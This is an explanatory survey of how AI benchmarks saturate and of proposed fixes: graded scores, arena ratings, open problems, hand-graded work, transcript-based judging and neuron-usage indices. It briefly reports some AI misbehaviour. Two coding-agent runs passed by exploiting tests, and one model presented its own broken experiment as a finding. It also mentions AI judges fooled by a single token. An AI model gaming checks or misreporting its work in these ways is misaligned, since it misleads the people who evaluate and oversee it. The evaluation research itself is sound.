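One task in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, is to speed up a slow database query. The test times the new query, checks whether it beats a threshold, and discards the time. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) found in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* that 18 of the benchmark's 89 tasks work this way. They re-ran 13 of the 18 with four models, three times each, changing the tests only to print the measured value. The whole experiment cost about $115. Three of the models had statistically tied pass rates. On one task, which all three passed every time, Claude Opus 5 typically made the program 10.9 times faster, while GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro made it 1.3 times faster, about as much as the reference solution.

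Three attempts per task are enough to show large differences on single tasks, but not to rank the models reliably. Of the tied pairs, only Opus and Gemini differed in the printed numbers, and that difference disappeared when Dong and colleagues counted only passing runs.

They also re-scored published runs from eight benchmarks and found two problems with pass/fail grading. The first is that a single mark per task gives little information. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, the top ten agents in September 2026 were within 3.6 points of each other, compared with 19.2 points two years earlier. Neighbors in the ranking were at most 1.4 points apart, but the benchmark can reliably detect only differences of about 6.3 points or more. The second problem is that the benchmark's automatic checks make errors larger than these gaps. Stricter checks rejected 17.7% of the typical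 agent's passing solutions. Correcting those verdicts reversed the order of 8 of 18 neighboring pairs, but removing the same share of passes at random reversed about as many.

A pass mark also caps the credit a model can get. ALE-Bench contains 40 programming contests in which entrants look for the best solution they can find. Contest scores separate its top ten models into three distinct groups. Dong and colleagues graded the same runs pass/fail against the median human contestant. Five models then passed 39 of the 40 contests, and all ten were statistically tied, although nearly half of all runs had beaten the median human. Giving extra credit for results above the median human's restored the three groups, but giving partial credit for results below it did not separate the models.

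A higher pass mark didn't solve the problem. When Dong and colleagues required models to match the contest winner, the newest top ten split into two groups, but 89% of the models released by the end of 2025 scored zero on every contest. A pass mark separates models well only when their ability is close to it, as item response theory would predict.

### A score with room above the expert

Dong and colleagues propose this score for each task:

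s = G × min(3, max(0, ln(J/J_base)/ln(J_ref/J_base)))

J is the measured quantity, such as running time. J_base is a baseline and J_ref is a strong human or expert result. G is 1 if the solution is valid and 0 if it is not. The baseline earns 0 and the expert's result earns 1. For a program that takes 100 seconds at first and 25 seconds after an expert has improved it, the scores are:

| Running time | Speedup | Pass/fail | Proposed score |
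|---|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | none | 0 | 0 |
| 50 seconds | 2 times | 0 | 0.5 |
| 25 seconds | 4 times | 1 | 1 |
| 12.5 seconds | 8 times | 1 | 1.5 |
| 6.25 seconds | 16 times | 1 | 2 |
| 1 second | 100 times | 1 | 3 (3.3 without the limit) |

Every halving of the running time adds half a point. The score is logarithmic because it should not depend on the unit of measurement, and because the credit for two improvements in a row should equal the sum of the credit for each. If f is the credit for improving the baseline by a factor of x, then f(xy) = f(x) + f(y), and the only continuous functions that satisfy this are multiples of log x. A score that rose in proportion to the improvement would depend on whether the evaluator measured time or speed. The one-second program would score 1.3 for time and 33 for speed.

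This score has a maximum of 3. Without it, tasks on which the expert barely beat the baseline would dominate the average. In SWE-fficiency, a benchmark of code speedups, the expert made one program only 1.001 times faster. A model that doubled the program's speed would score about 690 on that task. Dong and colleagues calculate that this one task would account for a third of the benchmark's total score. Only 4% of ALE-Bench runs reach the maximum, and if runs on a task reach it often, Dong and colleagues recommend replacing the reference with a better solution. Someone still has to maintain the test, although finding a better solution to an old task is probably easier than writing a new task.

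The new score did not help on every test. It increased the number of distinguishable groups in the top ten from two to three on AlgoTune, another test of code speedups. The number stayed at four on SWE-fficiency and fell from four to three on MLE-bench, which uses machine-learning competitions. Pass/fail grading already worked well on MLE-bench, and extreme values in some competition metrics made the graded scores noisier. The new score could not be tested on METR's published results because they were capped at the reference, but only 3.7% of those runs beat the reference anyway. Graded scoring seems most useful once many runs beat the pass mark.

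The approach also applies only where a task has a quantity to measure. Dong and colleagues examined 30 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, 30 from a test of computer use and 20 from a test of customer service, and none compared a quantity with a threshold. A score that can keep rising also gives models more to gain by cheating. In the re-run, two runs by GPT-5.3-Codex passed by exploiting the test instead of doing the work. Both had suspicious measurements, which made them easier to spot, but an evaluator who did not investigate would have given them extra credit.

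### Most quantities have a best possible value

Suppose the task is to plan a delivery route. The baseline is 150 km, an expert finds a route of 102 km, and the shortest possible route is 100 km. A perfect answer scores only 1.05, so the best models will all score between 1 and 1.05, and the test will saturate even without a formal limit. Physical tasks have similar limits. In one of Dong and colleagues' examples, the task is to design the lightest bracket that can carry a load, and the strength of the material sets a minimum weight.

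Evaluators often don't know the best possible value. If five models find routes of the same length, they may be equally able, or there may be no shorter route. Comparing the resources the models used can help a little. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, six agents had statistically tied scores, but the number of tokens they used per run differed by a factor of 7.3. Dong and colleagues warn that such differences mostly reflect prices and how much text a model writes, so they report cost separately from quality.

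A few quantities have no known limit. One is the rank of an elliptic curve, which measures how many independent rational solutions its equation has. Nobody knows whether ranks can grow forever. *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*, a Quanta Magazine article from November 2026, reports that AI-assisted searches had raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32 since August. But an increase of three in a few months would let us compare only the few systems that contributed to it, and people helped with the searches.

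### Ratings from head-to-head contests

A game against other players becomes a harder test as the opponents improve, but a single-player game does not. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its runs of the card game Slay the Spire at the base difficulty. Epoch AI could raise the difficulty, and at the hardest setting Astra won 17%, compared with about 85% for top human players. However, the game has a limited number of difficulty settings.

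The physicist Arpad Elo designed a rating system for chess in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts their results:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

R_A and R_B are the ratings. A lead of 100 points gives a 64% chance of winning, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. After each game, the winner takes points from the loser, and takes more if the win was unexpected. If 32 points are at stake, a player who beats someone rated 400 points higher gains 29, whereas the favorite would have gained 3 by winning. The formula is the Rasch model again, with an opponent's rating in place of an item's difficulty.

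Arenas for language models use the same idea. On Chatbot Arena, the best known, a user asks a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The ratings have no maximum because a new model can always beat the current leader. If five new models in a row each win 64% of contests against the one before, the fifth is rated 500 points above the original leader. The arena doesn't need to compare the oldest and newest models directly, as long as it keeps enough of the models in between to connect them.

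The ratings, like scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, measure only relative standing. A 100-point gap can separate two chess beginners or two grandmasters. A model's rating may also fall while the model stays the same, because better models have joined the comparison. If two models both give wrong and unsafe medical advice, the more polite one may win the vote, and its rating will rise.

The voters also limit what an arena can measure. The rules of chess decide who won, however strong the players are, but an arena relies on users to recognize the better answer. When users can't check either answer, their votes will be close to random or will depend on style, and a real difference in ability will shrink or disappear from the ratings. Even in games, ratings stop rising if the best players reach perfect play, as in tic-tac-toe, where two perfect players always draw.

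Developers can also game the ratings. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4. A developer that tests many variants and publishes only the best score benefits from luck. If 27 variants are equally good and each rating has a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average. Meta also promoted an arena score from an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that was tuned for conversation and differed from the released version. AI judges are cheaper than human voters, but Dong and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which a single token fooled one.

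A ranking can also change when the set of competitors changes. Dong and colleagues tested this with percentiles, which score each ALE-Bench run by its position among other models' runs. Adding or removing models reversed the order of up to a third of pairs. Elo ratings should be steadier if one number per model explains all the results. But if model A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, their ranking depends on how often each pair meets. An arena can reduce these changes by keeping some old models permanently, although the old models stop being informative once new ones almost always beat them.

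### Problems that nobody has solved

An evaluator can test for abilities beyond those of human experts by using questions that the experts have failed to answer. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* Open Problems collection contains unsolved mathematics problems whose solutions a program can check. One problem is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of 1s and −1s with 668 rows, in which any two rows match in exactly half their places. Finding one is extremely hard, but a computer can quickly check a proposed solution by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows. In August 2026, Epoch AI provisionally marked the problem as solved by AI after an Anthropic researcher reported a solution and credited three people and Claude.

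The most famous result so far is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. According to the Understanding AI article *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude and released it on November 20, 2026. A computer has checked every step. Success on a problem like this is much stronger evidence than a perfect score on a test with known answers. Claude could not have memorized the proof, because no proof existed, and generations of mathematicians had shown how hard the problem was.

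Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) calls AI's earlier contributions to research mathematics an "existence proof". These contributions show that AI can do such work at least once, under the conditions of that attempt, but calculating a success rate also requires the number of failures. A system that solves one in 20 such problems has a 64% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts, and a system that solves one in 1,000 has a 63% chance in 1,000 attempts. If each developer announced a single solution, outsiders could not tell that one system was 50 times more reliable than the other.

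Human contributions make the rate even harder to define. Mowshowitz describes Alpöge as guiding the approach to the Riemann hypothesis until Claude pulled far ahead near the end. Similar collaborations meant that Epoch AI had to change its rules. In August 2026, Epoch AI credited humans with solving a problem about the Mathieu group M23, a large algebraic structure, although one of the solvers said it was probably impossible to draw a sharp line between the human and AI reasoning. In September, it added the label "human + AI" for problems that AI was instrumental in solving but did not solve alone.

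A fixed list of open problems can give a success rate if every model gets the same attempts. Epoch AI runs each model four times on every problem in its collection, with up to a million tokens per attempt. GPT-6 Astra had two successes out of 68 on Adamczewski and Bloom's FrontierMath Erdős, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.4% to 10% for its true success rate on problems of this kind.

The rate also depends on how people chose the problems and which ones they later removed. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that AI had proved a 2019 conjecture that the mathematicians Will Brian and Paul Larson had been unable to prove. Epoch AI later removed the problem because it no longer considered it notable enough. It removed two other problems because their checking programs might reject correct solutions, and another because the counterexample solvers were meant to find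 might be too large to check. In June 2026, it stopped displaying failed AI attempts on its website, which makes it harder for outsiders to see how often models fail.

An open problem is also a fair test only until someone publishes a solution, because later models may learn it in training. If Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis and the proof were published, nobody could reliably use that problem to compare Claude with next year's models. The problems that remain will tend to be harder than those already solved. A test made of 50 open problems also still has a maximum score of 50, even though mathematics will not run out of open questions.

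### Real work, graded by hand

Most work has no quantity to measure and no program that can check the result. In October's round of tests, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own office, in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data center research and research design. Each model got a Google account, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task without help. Epoch AI's staff graded the results by the standards they apply to each other's work.

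*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch AI would still have rejected or revised every piece of work. The models may have met the easier requirements first. For example, they proposed promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. A score of 65% therefore does not mean that AI is about two-thirds of the way to doing the job.

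The leaders were no longer tied in the November round. Hong found that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center, but none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

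The 17-point gap suggests that a general index can hide differences that matter to an employer, but it comes from very few tasks. If there were again 11 tasks, and the gap between the two models had a standard deviation of 25 points across them, the 95% interval for the average gap would run from about 0 to 34 points, so the gap is probably real but its size is uncertain.

The grading also has a maximum. A score of 100% means Epoch AI would accept the work, and better work scores no higher. Epoch AI has already removed a simple charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try. The same kind of cap hid the differences between the best models on ALE-Bench.

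The Remote Labor Index, a larger test with 240 freelance projects, has a similar cap. Human evaluators compare each AI result with a professional's work and judge whether a paying client would accept it. Scale Labs, which publishes a leaderboard for the index, describes a three-point scale on which work can fail, meet the standard or exceed it. The main score, the automation rate, treats the top two grades the same. The leaderboard also has Elo ratings, which are based on direct comparisons between two AI results. These can separate models even when nearly all of them fail, and could still do so if nearly all passed.

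Scores on the index are still far from the maximum. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best automation rate rose from 2.5% (six projects) at launch to 15.8% (38 projects) for Claude Fable 5. Brand and Burnham (2026) caution in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that even high scores would not show that AI could do a whole job, because the projects are well defined and relatively self-contained.

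### Can the graders keep up?

A small group can still manage the grading. Testing six models on 11 tasks produces 66 pieces of work, and Epoch AI published its November results less than four weeks after the October ones. The Remote Labor Index requires more grading, with three evaluators per project and 720 judgments for each new model, but a large developer could still manage it.

The quality of the grading is harder to guarantee. Scale Labs reports that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time on whether work passed, but when almost everything fails, evaluators would often agree by chance. If two evaluators each passed a random 2.5% of projects, they would agree 95% of the time. At a pass rate of 15.8%, chance agreement would fall to 73%, so 94.4% agreement would be much better evidence that the evaluators were applying a common standard.

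Some mistakes are also hard to find in the finished work. In one of Epoch AI's October tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A grader who read only the conclusion could easily have believed it. Finding the error required someone who understood the experiment to check its setup, and such checks will take longer as projects get longer.

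Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work, so they can't yet take over the grading. Human graders can probably keep up as long as the models make mistakes a professional would recognize. After that, graders could wait to see whether a model's software keeps working or its research finding holds up, but this could take months, and by then the developer may have replaced the model.

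## Can correct answers and a model's internals reveal ability that scores miss?

Two of the survey's four directions are attempts to use information that is lost when answers are marked only right or wrong. One is to read the transcripts of how models reached their answers, and the other is to measure how much of their internal machinery the models used.

### Predicting ability from correct answers

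*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), from LASR Labs, the UK AI Security Institute and other groups, tests the first idea by simulating saturation with past models. The researchers grouped models by the half-year of their release. To predict the abilities of the early 2026 models, for example, they used the late 2025 models, whose abilities they already knew, as references. They counted an item as saturated if the three strongest reference models all answered it correctly. They then applied item response theory to the remaining, harder items to estimate the true abilities they were trying to predict.

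The prediction methods received only transcripts in which the model had answered correctly, drawn from up to 100 saturated items. The main test covered 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, all of which show their reasoning. It used science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity items from benchmarks such as GPQA Diamond, competition mathematics, SWE-bench and a collection of hacking challenges.

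| Method | How it works | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Gives every new model the average ability of the reference models | 1.37 |
| Text features | Measures properties such as length, hedging words and number of tool calls | 0.86 |
| Embeddings | Turns each transcript into a list of numbers that represents its content | 1.01 |
| Absolute scoring | An AI judge rates one transcript at a time from 1 to 10 | 1.01 |
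| Pairwise judging | An AI judge compares two transcripts and picks the more capable model | 0.26 |

The baseline's squared error was about 5.3 times that of pairwise judging. Pairwise estimates were typically off by about 0.5 units of ability, compared with 1.2 for the baseline. None of the other three methods significantly beat the baseline on the study's main statistical test, which also penalizes instability. But embeddings and absolute scoring had significantly lower squared error than the baseline, so the transcripts they used were probably of some use.

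For pairwise judging, the judge is one of the strongest reference models. It sees each pair of transcripts in both orders, because AI judges can favor whichever comes first. The researchers then convert its verdicts into an estimate of ability:

estimate = θ + (1/k) × ln((w + 1)/(n − w + 1))

Here θ is the reference model's ability, n is the number of comparisons and w is the number the new model won. The sensitivity k measures how strongly the judge's verdicts respond to a real difference in ability. The researchers estimate it by having the judge compare the reference models with each other. If a new model wins 30 of 40 comparisons and k is 0.8, the logarithm is 1.04 and the new model is about 1.3 units above the reference. The final prediction averages such estimates over all the reference models and benchmarks, and pulls the result slightly toward the reference models' average.

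At September 2026 prices, judging a half-year's models cost between $55 and $105. Judging a tenth of the items cost about $6 and was enough to beat the baseline in coding and cybersecurity.

### A weak baseline

The baseline predicts that new models will be no better than those of the previous half-year, so it is nearly always too low. A forecaster without transcripts could do better by assuming that average ability will rise as much as it did in the previous half-year. The table uses the study's published abilities to estimate how much of the baseline's squared error this forecast would have removed.

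| Domain and period | Trend forecast | Pairwise judging |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, early 2026 | 87% | 93% |
| Cybersecurity, early 2026 | 85% | 88% |
| Science, early 2026 | 74% | 44% |
| Science, late 2025 | 56% | 80% |
| Mathematics, late 2025 | 76% | 88% |

The comparison is rough, because the trend forecast uses abilities estimated from all items and the study measured its errors on the harder ones. Progress in mathematics slowed in early 2026, and both methods did worse than the baseline there, with the trend forecast further behind. Still, much of the 5.3-fold improvement seems to come from recognizing that the new models are better as a group. Judging adds most when models released in the same half-year differ widely, as they did in late 2025, because a trend gives them all the same value.

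The gains are also smaller in the study's own checks. In a statistical model that allows for differences between domains, pairwise judging has an estimated 0.42 times the baseline's error (95% range 0.20 to 0.93), a 2.4-fold improvement. The gain is clear in coding and cybersecurity but uncertain in science and mathematics.

The results also depend on how saturation is defined. In the main test, weaker models could still fail items that the three strongest references had passed. When the researchers kept only items that every reference and new model answered correctly, the error of pairwise judging rose from 0.19 to 0.49 times that of a baseline that guesses no progress. On these items, the ratio was 0.19 in coding but 1.18 in science, where the judge did worse than the baseline. A short science answer that every model gets right may contain little that distinguishes the models, while agents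 can reach the same working program in very different ways.

### What the judge responds to

The useful information was spread through the transcripts. In mathematics and coding, removing the first, middle or last third made no significant difference. In cybersecurity, the end mattered more, and removing the last third raised the error by 0.43.

The researchers also hid one kind of content at a time. Hiding the model's reasoning raised the error from 0.18 to 0.62 in coding, from 0.20 to 0.75 in cybersecurity and from 0.27 to 0.94 in science. Hiding the tool calls and their results raised the error about fourfold in cybersecurity but had no effect in coding, although they make up about half of the transcripts in both. Hiding the messages that models wrote outside their reasoning made no significant difference in any domain.

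A judge may be responding to style instead of ability. In one example, two models correctly found the possible energies of a simple quantum system. The weaker model recalled the standard result in 722 characters, and the stronger one derived it in 2,141. The judge preferred the derivation whichever answer came first, and praised its rigor. It didn't notice that the derivation gives the sum of two squares as 1 when the sum is 2. When the judge rated the two transcripts separately, it gave both a 6.

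Length alone can't explain the results, because predictions from the text features, which included length, were much less accurate. But the example suggests a developer could raise its model's apparent ability by training it to write out derivations, and a strong model trained to be brief could look weak. Showing the judge more items might not fix this. In mathematics in early 2026, predictions got worse as the judge saw more items, which is what a consistent bias would cause.

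### When a new kind of model arrives

The researchers repeated the test for science and mathematics on earlier periods, back to early 2024. Pairwise judging did not improve on the baseline in four of the ten cases: mathematics in early 2024, early 2025 and early 2026, and science in late 2024.

The largest failure came in early 2025, with the first reasoning models in the study. Judges from late 2024 placed five of these models between 2.1 and 3.0 units below their true ability in mathematics. The mean squared error was 6.20 for these five, compared with 0.24 for the three ordinary models released in the same period. Removing the long reasoning from the transcripts lowered the error only to 3.37, so the extra text did not account for all of the error. The text features did far worse, with a squared error of 578 across all eight models.

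A large gap in ability was not enough to cause such failures. In the main test, pairwise judging's error did not grow as new models moved further beyond the best reference model, while the other methods' errors did. The early 2025 models solved problems in a new way, and the late 2024 models had given the researchers no examples to calibrate on.

Closed models add another difficulty, because their developers usually hide the reasoning. The researchers tested six of them on coding, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, with reasoning hidden for every model, and pairwise judging beat the baseline on all six. But coding was a favorable choice, because even with reasoning hidden, the coding error in the earlier test was 0.62, far below the baseline's 2.14. In science, where reasoning makes up more than 90% of the transcript, the error without it was 0.94, above the baseline's 0.65. The method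 may therefore be of little use for a closed model that only answers science questions.

The method still needs hard items, because it depends on knowing the reference models' abilities. Without new hard items, evaluators would have to keep using older references. The researchers tested this in science for the early 2026 models. The error was 0.25 with references from the previous half-year and 0.47 with references one half-year older, slightly worse than the baseline's 0.45 with the newest references. With references from 2023, the error was 10.39. On this evidence, transcripts can keep a saturated science test useful for about six months after the last good measurement on harder items.

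### Counting active neurons

The second proposal is the Model Utilization Index, which treats low effort as a sign of ability. Cao, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *Model Utility Law*, measure a model's effort in four steps:

1. The model answers an item. For each neuron in the network's feed-forward layers, the evaluator calculates how strongly it raised the score of the tokens that the model wrote.
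2. In each layer, the neurons with the highest scores count as active for that answer. The cutoff is one neuron in a thousand.
3. The evaluator combines the active neurons from all the items in a test, counting each neuron once.
4. The index is the number of these neurons divided by the number of neurons in the model.

Suppose a model has 30 layers of 10,000 neurons each, or 300,000 in all. About ten neurons per layer count as active for each answer, 300 in total. If the answers to a whole test activate 10,500 different neurons, the index is 3.5%, the value Cao and colleagues report for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K. If every answer activated the same 300 neurons, the index would be 0.1%.

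The "effort" index measures how much the set of important neurons changes from question to question. A low value means that the model reuses the same neurons, which could indicate a general method or a narrow set of habits. The name is slightly misleading, because the index can't show that a model worked harder on one question than another. The cutoff largely fixes how many neurons count for any one answer.

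A second version of the index counts features instead of neurons. One neuron often responds to several unrelated ideas, so researchers train a separate network, called a sparse autoencoder, to represent the model's activity as a combination of more distinct features. The evaluator then counts the 50 most active features in each layer. Few models have a public sparse autoencoder. Cao and colleagues accept that this rules out fair comparisons between models, so most of their results use neurons.

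An ablation experiment gives good evidence that the chosen neurons matter. Switching off the neurons selected on GSM8K reduced accuracy on that test much faster than switching off the same number at random. Accuracy on the science test ARC-Challenge fell more slowly, as it should if the selected neurons are mainly used for arithmetic.

### The utility law

Cao and colleagues measured the index on seven benchmarks with 28,708 items in total: GSM8K and MATH for mathematics, ARC-Challenge for science, HumanEval and MBPP for programming, and BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU for general tasks. Most of the models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters and came from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and OLMo families. For eight of them, on all the benchmarks except MMLU combined, the index followed this curve:

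index = 26.049 − 3.534 × ln(score)

The curve gives an index of 14.7% at a score of 25%, 12.2% at 50% and 9.8% at 100%, so each doubling of the score lowers the index by about 2.4 percentage points. The researchers call this relationship the utility law. They suggest that 9.8% may be the lowest usage to expect from a model, though they warn that this value may not be precise.

The law itself does not help with saturation. If every model lay exactly on the curve, an evaluator could calculate the index from the score, and measuring it would add no information. The curve is also nearly flat near the ceiling, where a rise in score from 95% to 100% lowers the index by less than 0.2 points. The index is useful only if a model's distance from the curve reveals something about its ability.

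Some models fall far from the curve. When fitted to the published values for six general-purpose models, the same kind of curve explains about 88% of the variation in the index on GSM8K, but only about 28% on BIG-Bench Hard. Llama-3.1-8B scored 65% on BIG-Bench Hard and Llama-2-7B scored 26%, yet their indices were almost equal, at 9.0% and 8.7%. When Cao and colleagues scored the neurons in other ways, the inverse relation mostly held, but they found more outliers.

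### Four corollaries

From the law they derive four uses for the index. The first is to monitor training by following the score and the index together:

| Score | Index | Name | Suggested meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Falls | Evolving | The model is becoming more capable in general |
| Rises | Rises | Accumulating | Training has emphasized one ability |
| Falls | Rises | Coarsening | The model is getting worse at this task |
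| Falls | Falls | Collapsing | The model is breaking down more widely |

CodeLlama, for example, is Llama 2 with extra training on code. It scores 34% on HumanEval, compared with 16% for Llama 2, and its index is 2.0% rather than 1.0%, so it accumulated on programming. On GSM8K, its score is slightly lower than Llama 2's and its index is higher, so it coarsened on mathematics.

The second use is to detect contamination. Cao and colleagues trained three models on leaked test items and expected both their scores and the index to rise. As expected, after Qwen2.5-7B was trained on the leaked mathematics items, its GSM8K score rose from 84.5% to 98.1% and its index from 2.4% to 2.8%.

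The index can also be used to compare models fairly, by dividing each model's score by the square root of its index. A lower index gives a higher ratio. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B scores 86.5% and Gemma-2-9B scores 82.3%, but Gemma's lower index gives it the higher ratio, 51.0 to 46.2. Across nine models and six benchmarks, rankings by this ratio had an average correlation of 0.89 with a reference ranking, compared with 0.86 for rankings by score alone.

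This is weak support, because they assembled the reference ranking by hand, guided by their own chart of the index against scores. The index therefore helped shape the ranking used to test it. They reply that no accepted ranking exists, and that even Chatbot Arena ratings favor certain styles and closely follow GSM8K scores. That is fair, but results on harder tests would have been a more independent standard.

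The fourth use is to measure the diversity of test items. For a given model, a more varied set of items should activate more neurons. About 600 items covering mathematics, coding and general tasks activated as many neurons as 1,200 items of a single kind. This is the most convincing of the four uses because it needs no assumption about which model is better. *EffiEval* (2025) uses this idea to choose a small part of a benchmark that activates as many neurons as possible, so evaluators can run fewer items with less loss of coverage. *Do LLMs Signal When They're Right?* (2025) uses the same definition of an active neuron to study how activation patterns relate to performance.

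### Memorized answers can be cheap

Cao and colleagues argue that language models need more effort to give memorized answers, because memorizing test items takes over neurons that the model needs for other tasks. In people, low effort could be the sign of a leak, since a person can give a memorized answer with very little effort.

The results mostly agree. Across the three models, the leaks raised 11 scores on the contaminated tests, and the index rose in nine of those cases. The exceptions were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on MBPP. Llama-2-7B's score rose from 25% to 50% while its index fell from 1.7% to 1.5%. The chart labels a higher score with a lower index "evolving", which is supposed to mean better general ability, but here the pattern came from training on the answers.

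The paper concedes that on the contaminated test itself, a leak looks much like honest training on the same subject. It tells the two apart by scores on other tests, which it says collapse only for contaminated models. But its published values show the same pattern in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics specialist with no deliberate leak. That model scores 66% on ARC-Challenge, against 87% for the general version, and its index is also lower, at 3.3% against 5.4%. An evaluator who relied on this pattern would accuse an ordinary specialist model of cheating.

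The index also gives odd results for models of different sizes. Qwen2.5-14B and the 7-billion-parameter version both score about 85% on GSM8K, but the larger model's index is 5.3% and the smaller one's is 2.3%. The larger model scores higher on MMLU, 77% to 71%, yet its index there is again much higher. Judged by effort, it should be the weaker model. Cao and colleagues describe their results for larger models as basically consistent with the law, but this pair doesn't fit it.

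The same data allow a small version of the transcript study's test. If the index reveals hidden ability, then among models with similar scores on an easy test, those with a lower index should do better on a harder one. For the seven models that scored between 79% and 87% on GSM8K, the correlation between their GSM8K index and their score on the harder MATH benchmark is 0.02. Among the five with 7 to 9 billion parameters, it is −0.16, which is in the expected direction but very weak. Seven models are too few to rule out a real relationship, but these results don't support one.

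### Mixture-of-experts models

Many recent models have a mixture-of-experts design, which divides their layers into blocks called experts. A router chooses a few experts for each token, so most of the model is idle at any moment. In September 2025, Ying, Lin and colleagues extended the index to these models in *Beyond Benchmarks*, which covers 13 models and ten checkpoints from the training of another, OLMoE. They calculate the share of neurons a model used out of the total across all experts, including the idle ones.

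Newer models in the same family tended to score higher and use a smaller share. For example, Qwen3-Next scored 94% on GSM8K with an index of 5.6%, while the earlier Qwen3-30B scored 90% with an index of 7.2%. The paper treats this as a sign of better generalization, but it explicitly assumes that the newer models generalize better, which still needs testing.

Comparisons between families are harder to interpret:

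| Model | GSM8K score | GSM8K index | MMLU score | MMLU index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-MoE | 59.6% | 1.6% | 44.8% | 14.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 87.9% | 1.6% | 80.1% | 6.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.7% | 4.4% | 84.5% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-Next | 93.6% | 5.6% | 84.7% | 25.7% |

The paper suggests that the low values for OpenAI's GPT-OSS models may explain why GPT-5 works well for users. But GPT-5 is a different model, and outsiders can't examine its neurons. DeepSeek-MoE, an older and much weaker model, has the same index on GSM8K as GPT-OSS-20B. GPT-OSS-20B also has a far lower index than GPT-OSS-120B, which does better on MMLU.

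The result also depends on how the evaluator scores the neurons. The paper reports that GPT-OSS always has the lowest index among models of its size. But in the paper's own check, which uses each neuron's raw activity, two DeepSeek models of similar size have lower values than GPT-OSS-20B on all four benchmarks tested. On GSM8K, their values are 2.9% and 3.4%, compared with 4.7% for GPT-OSS-20B.

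Across OLMoE checkpoints, the index rises early in training and falls later, which the paper interprets as a move from memorizing to using neurons more efficiently. But the index can fall while the model still has little ability. Between one trillion and five trillion training tokens, OLMoE's index on GSM8K fell from 10.5% to 6.2%, but its score rose only from 3.6% to 6.0%.

The paper acknowledges that a direct, quantitative link between the index and generalization is still hard to establish, and that researchers still disagree about how best to interpret neurons. These are serious limitations for a measure meant to reveal ability beyond the test.

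### What each method assumes about future models

Pairwise judging assumes that the signs of ability in a transcript stay the same from one half-year to the next, but reasoning models broke that assumption in early 2025. The index assumes that more capable models will keep reusing a smaller share of their neurons, whatever their size and design. That assumption already fails for some pairs of existing models, so it is a poor basis for comparing a new design with an old one.

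The first assumption is easier to check, because an evaluator can test each new group of models on a few hard items and measure how far off the judge was. The same check would work for the index, but neither paper predicts scores on held-out harder items, so nobody knows how large the index's errors would be.

The two methods also require different access to the model. Outsiders can run pairwise judging on any model whose answers they can collect, though it is less accurate when the developer hides the reasoning. The index requires the model's weights, which the developers of the leading closed models do not release. Those developers could publish their own index values, but outsiders could not verify them.

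Both methods would also become less reliable if developers trained models to do well on them. A developer could reward transcripts that an AI judge rates highly, or add a penalty for using many neurons. Cao and colleagues propose using their 9.8% minimum to guide training. A model trained toward that value would have a low index because of the penalty, and an evaluator could no longer tell from the index whether the model was also more capable.

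For now, transcripts are the better source of extra information, especially for coding agents, which leave long records of what they did. The index seems more useful for choosing varied test items or following one model through training than for ranking models.

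## What happens to safety decisions when the tests run out?

When a benchmark saturates, people who only want to rank models can wait for a harder one, but a developer deciding whether a model is safe to release has less time and more at stake. Many developers make this decision under a safety framework, a document that describes how they will manage risks as their models become more capable. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). A typical framework specifies the safeguards a model needs once it has a particular dangerous ability. To release a model without those safeguards, the developer has to argue, usually from test results, that the model lacks the ability.

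### Showing an ability and ruling one out

Suppose a framework requires stricter safeguards once a model can break into well-defended computer networks. The developer tests for this ability with 40 practice hacking challenges. Assume a model's odds of success are 20 times lower on a real, well-defended network than on any one of the challenges.

| Score on the test | True pass rate on such challenges | Implied success rate on real networks |
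|---|---|---|
| 4 of 40 | at most 21% | at most 1.3% |
| 40 of 40 | at least 93% | at least 39%, with no upper limit |

The limits hold with 95% confidence. The low score is good evidence that the first model lacks the ability. The perfect score can't support the same claim for the second model, whose success rate on real networks could be 40% or 99%. If the developer's next model is far better, it will also score 40 out of 40, so the test won't detect the improvement. But the perfect score doesn't prove that the second model is dangerous, because the factor of 20 is an assumption, and real networks may be much harder than it implies.

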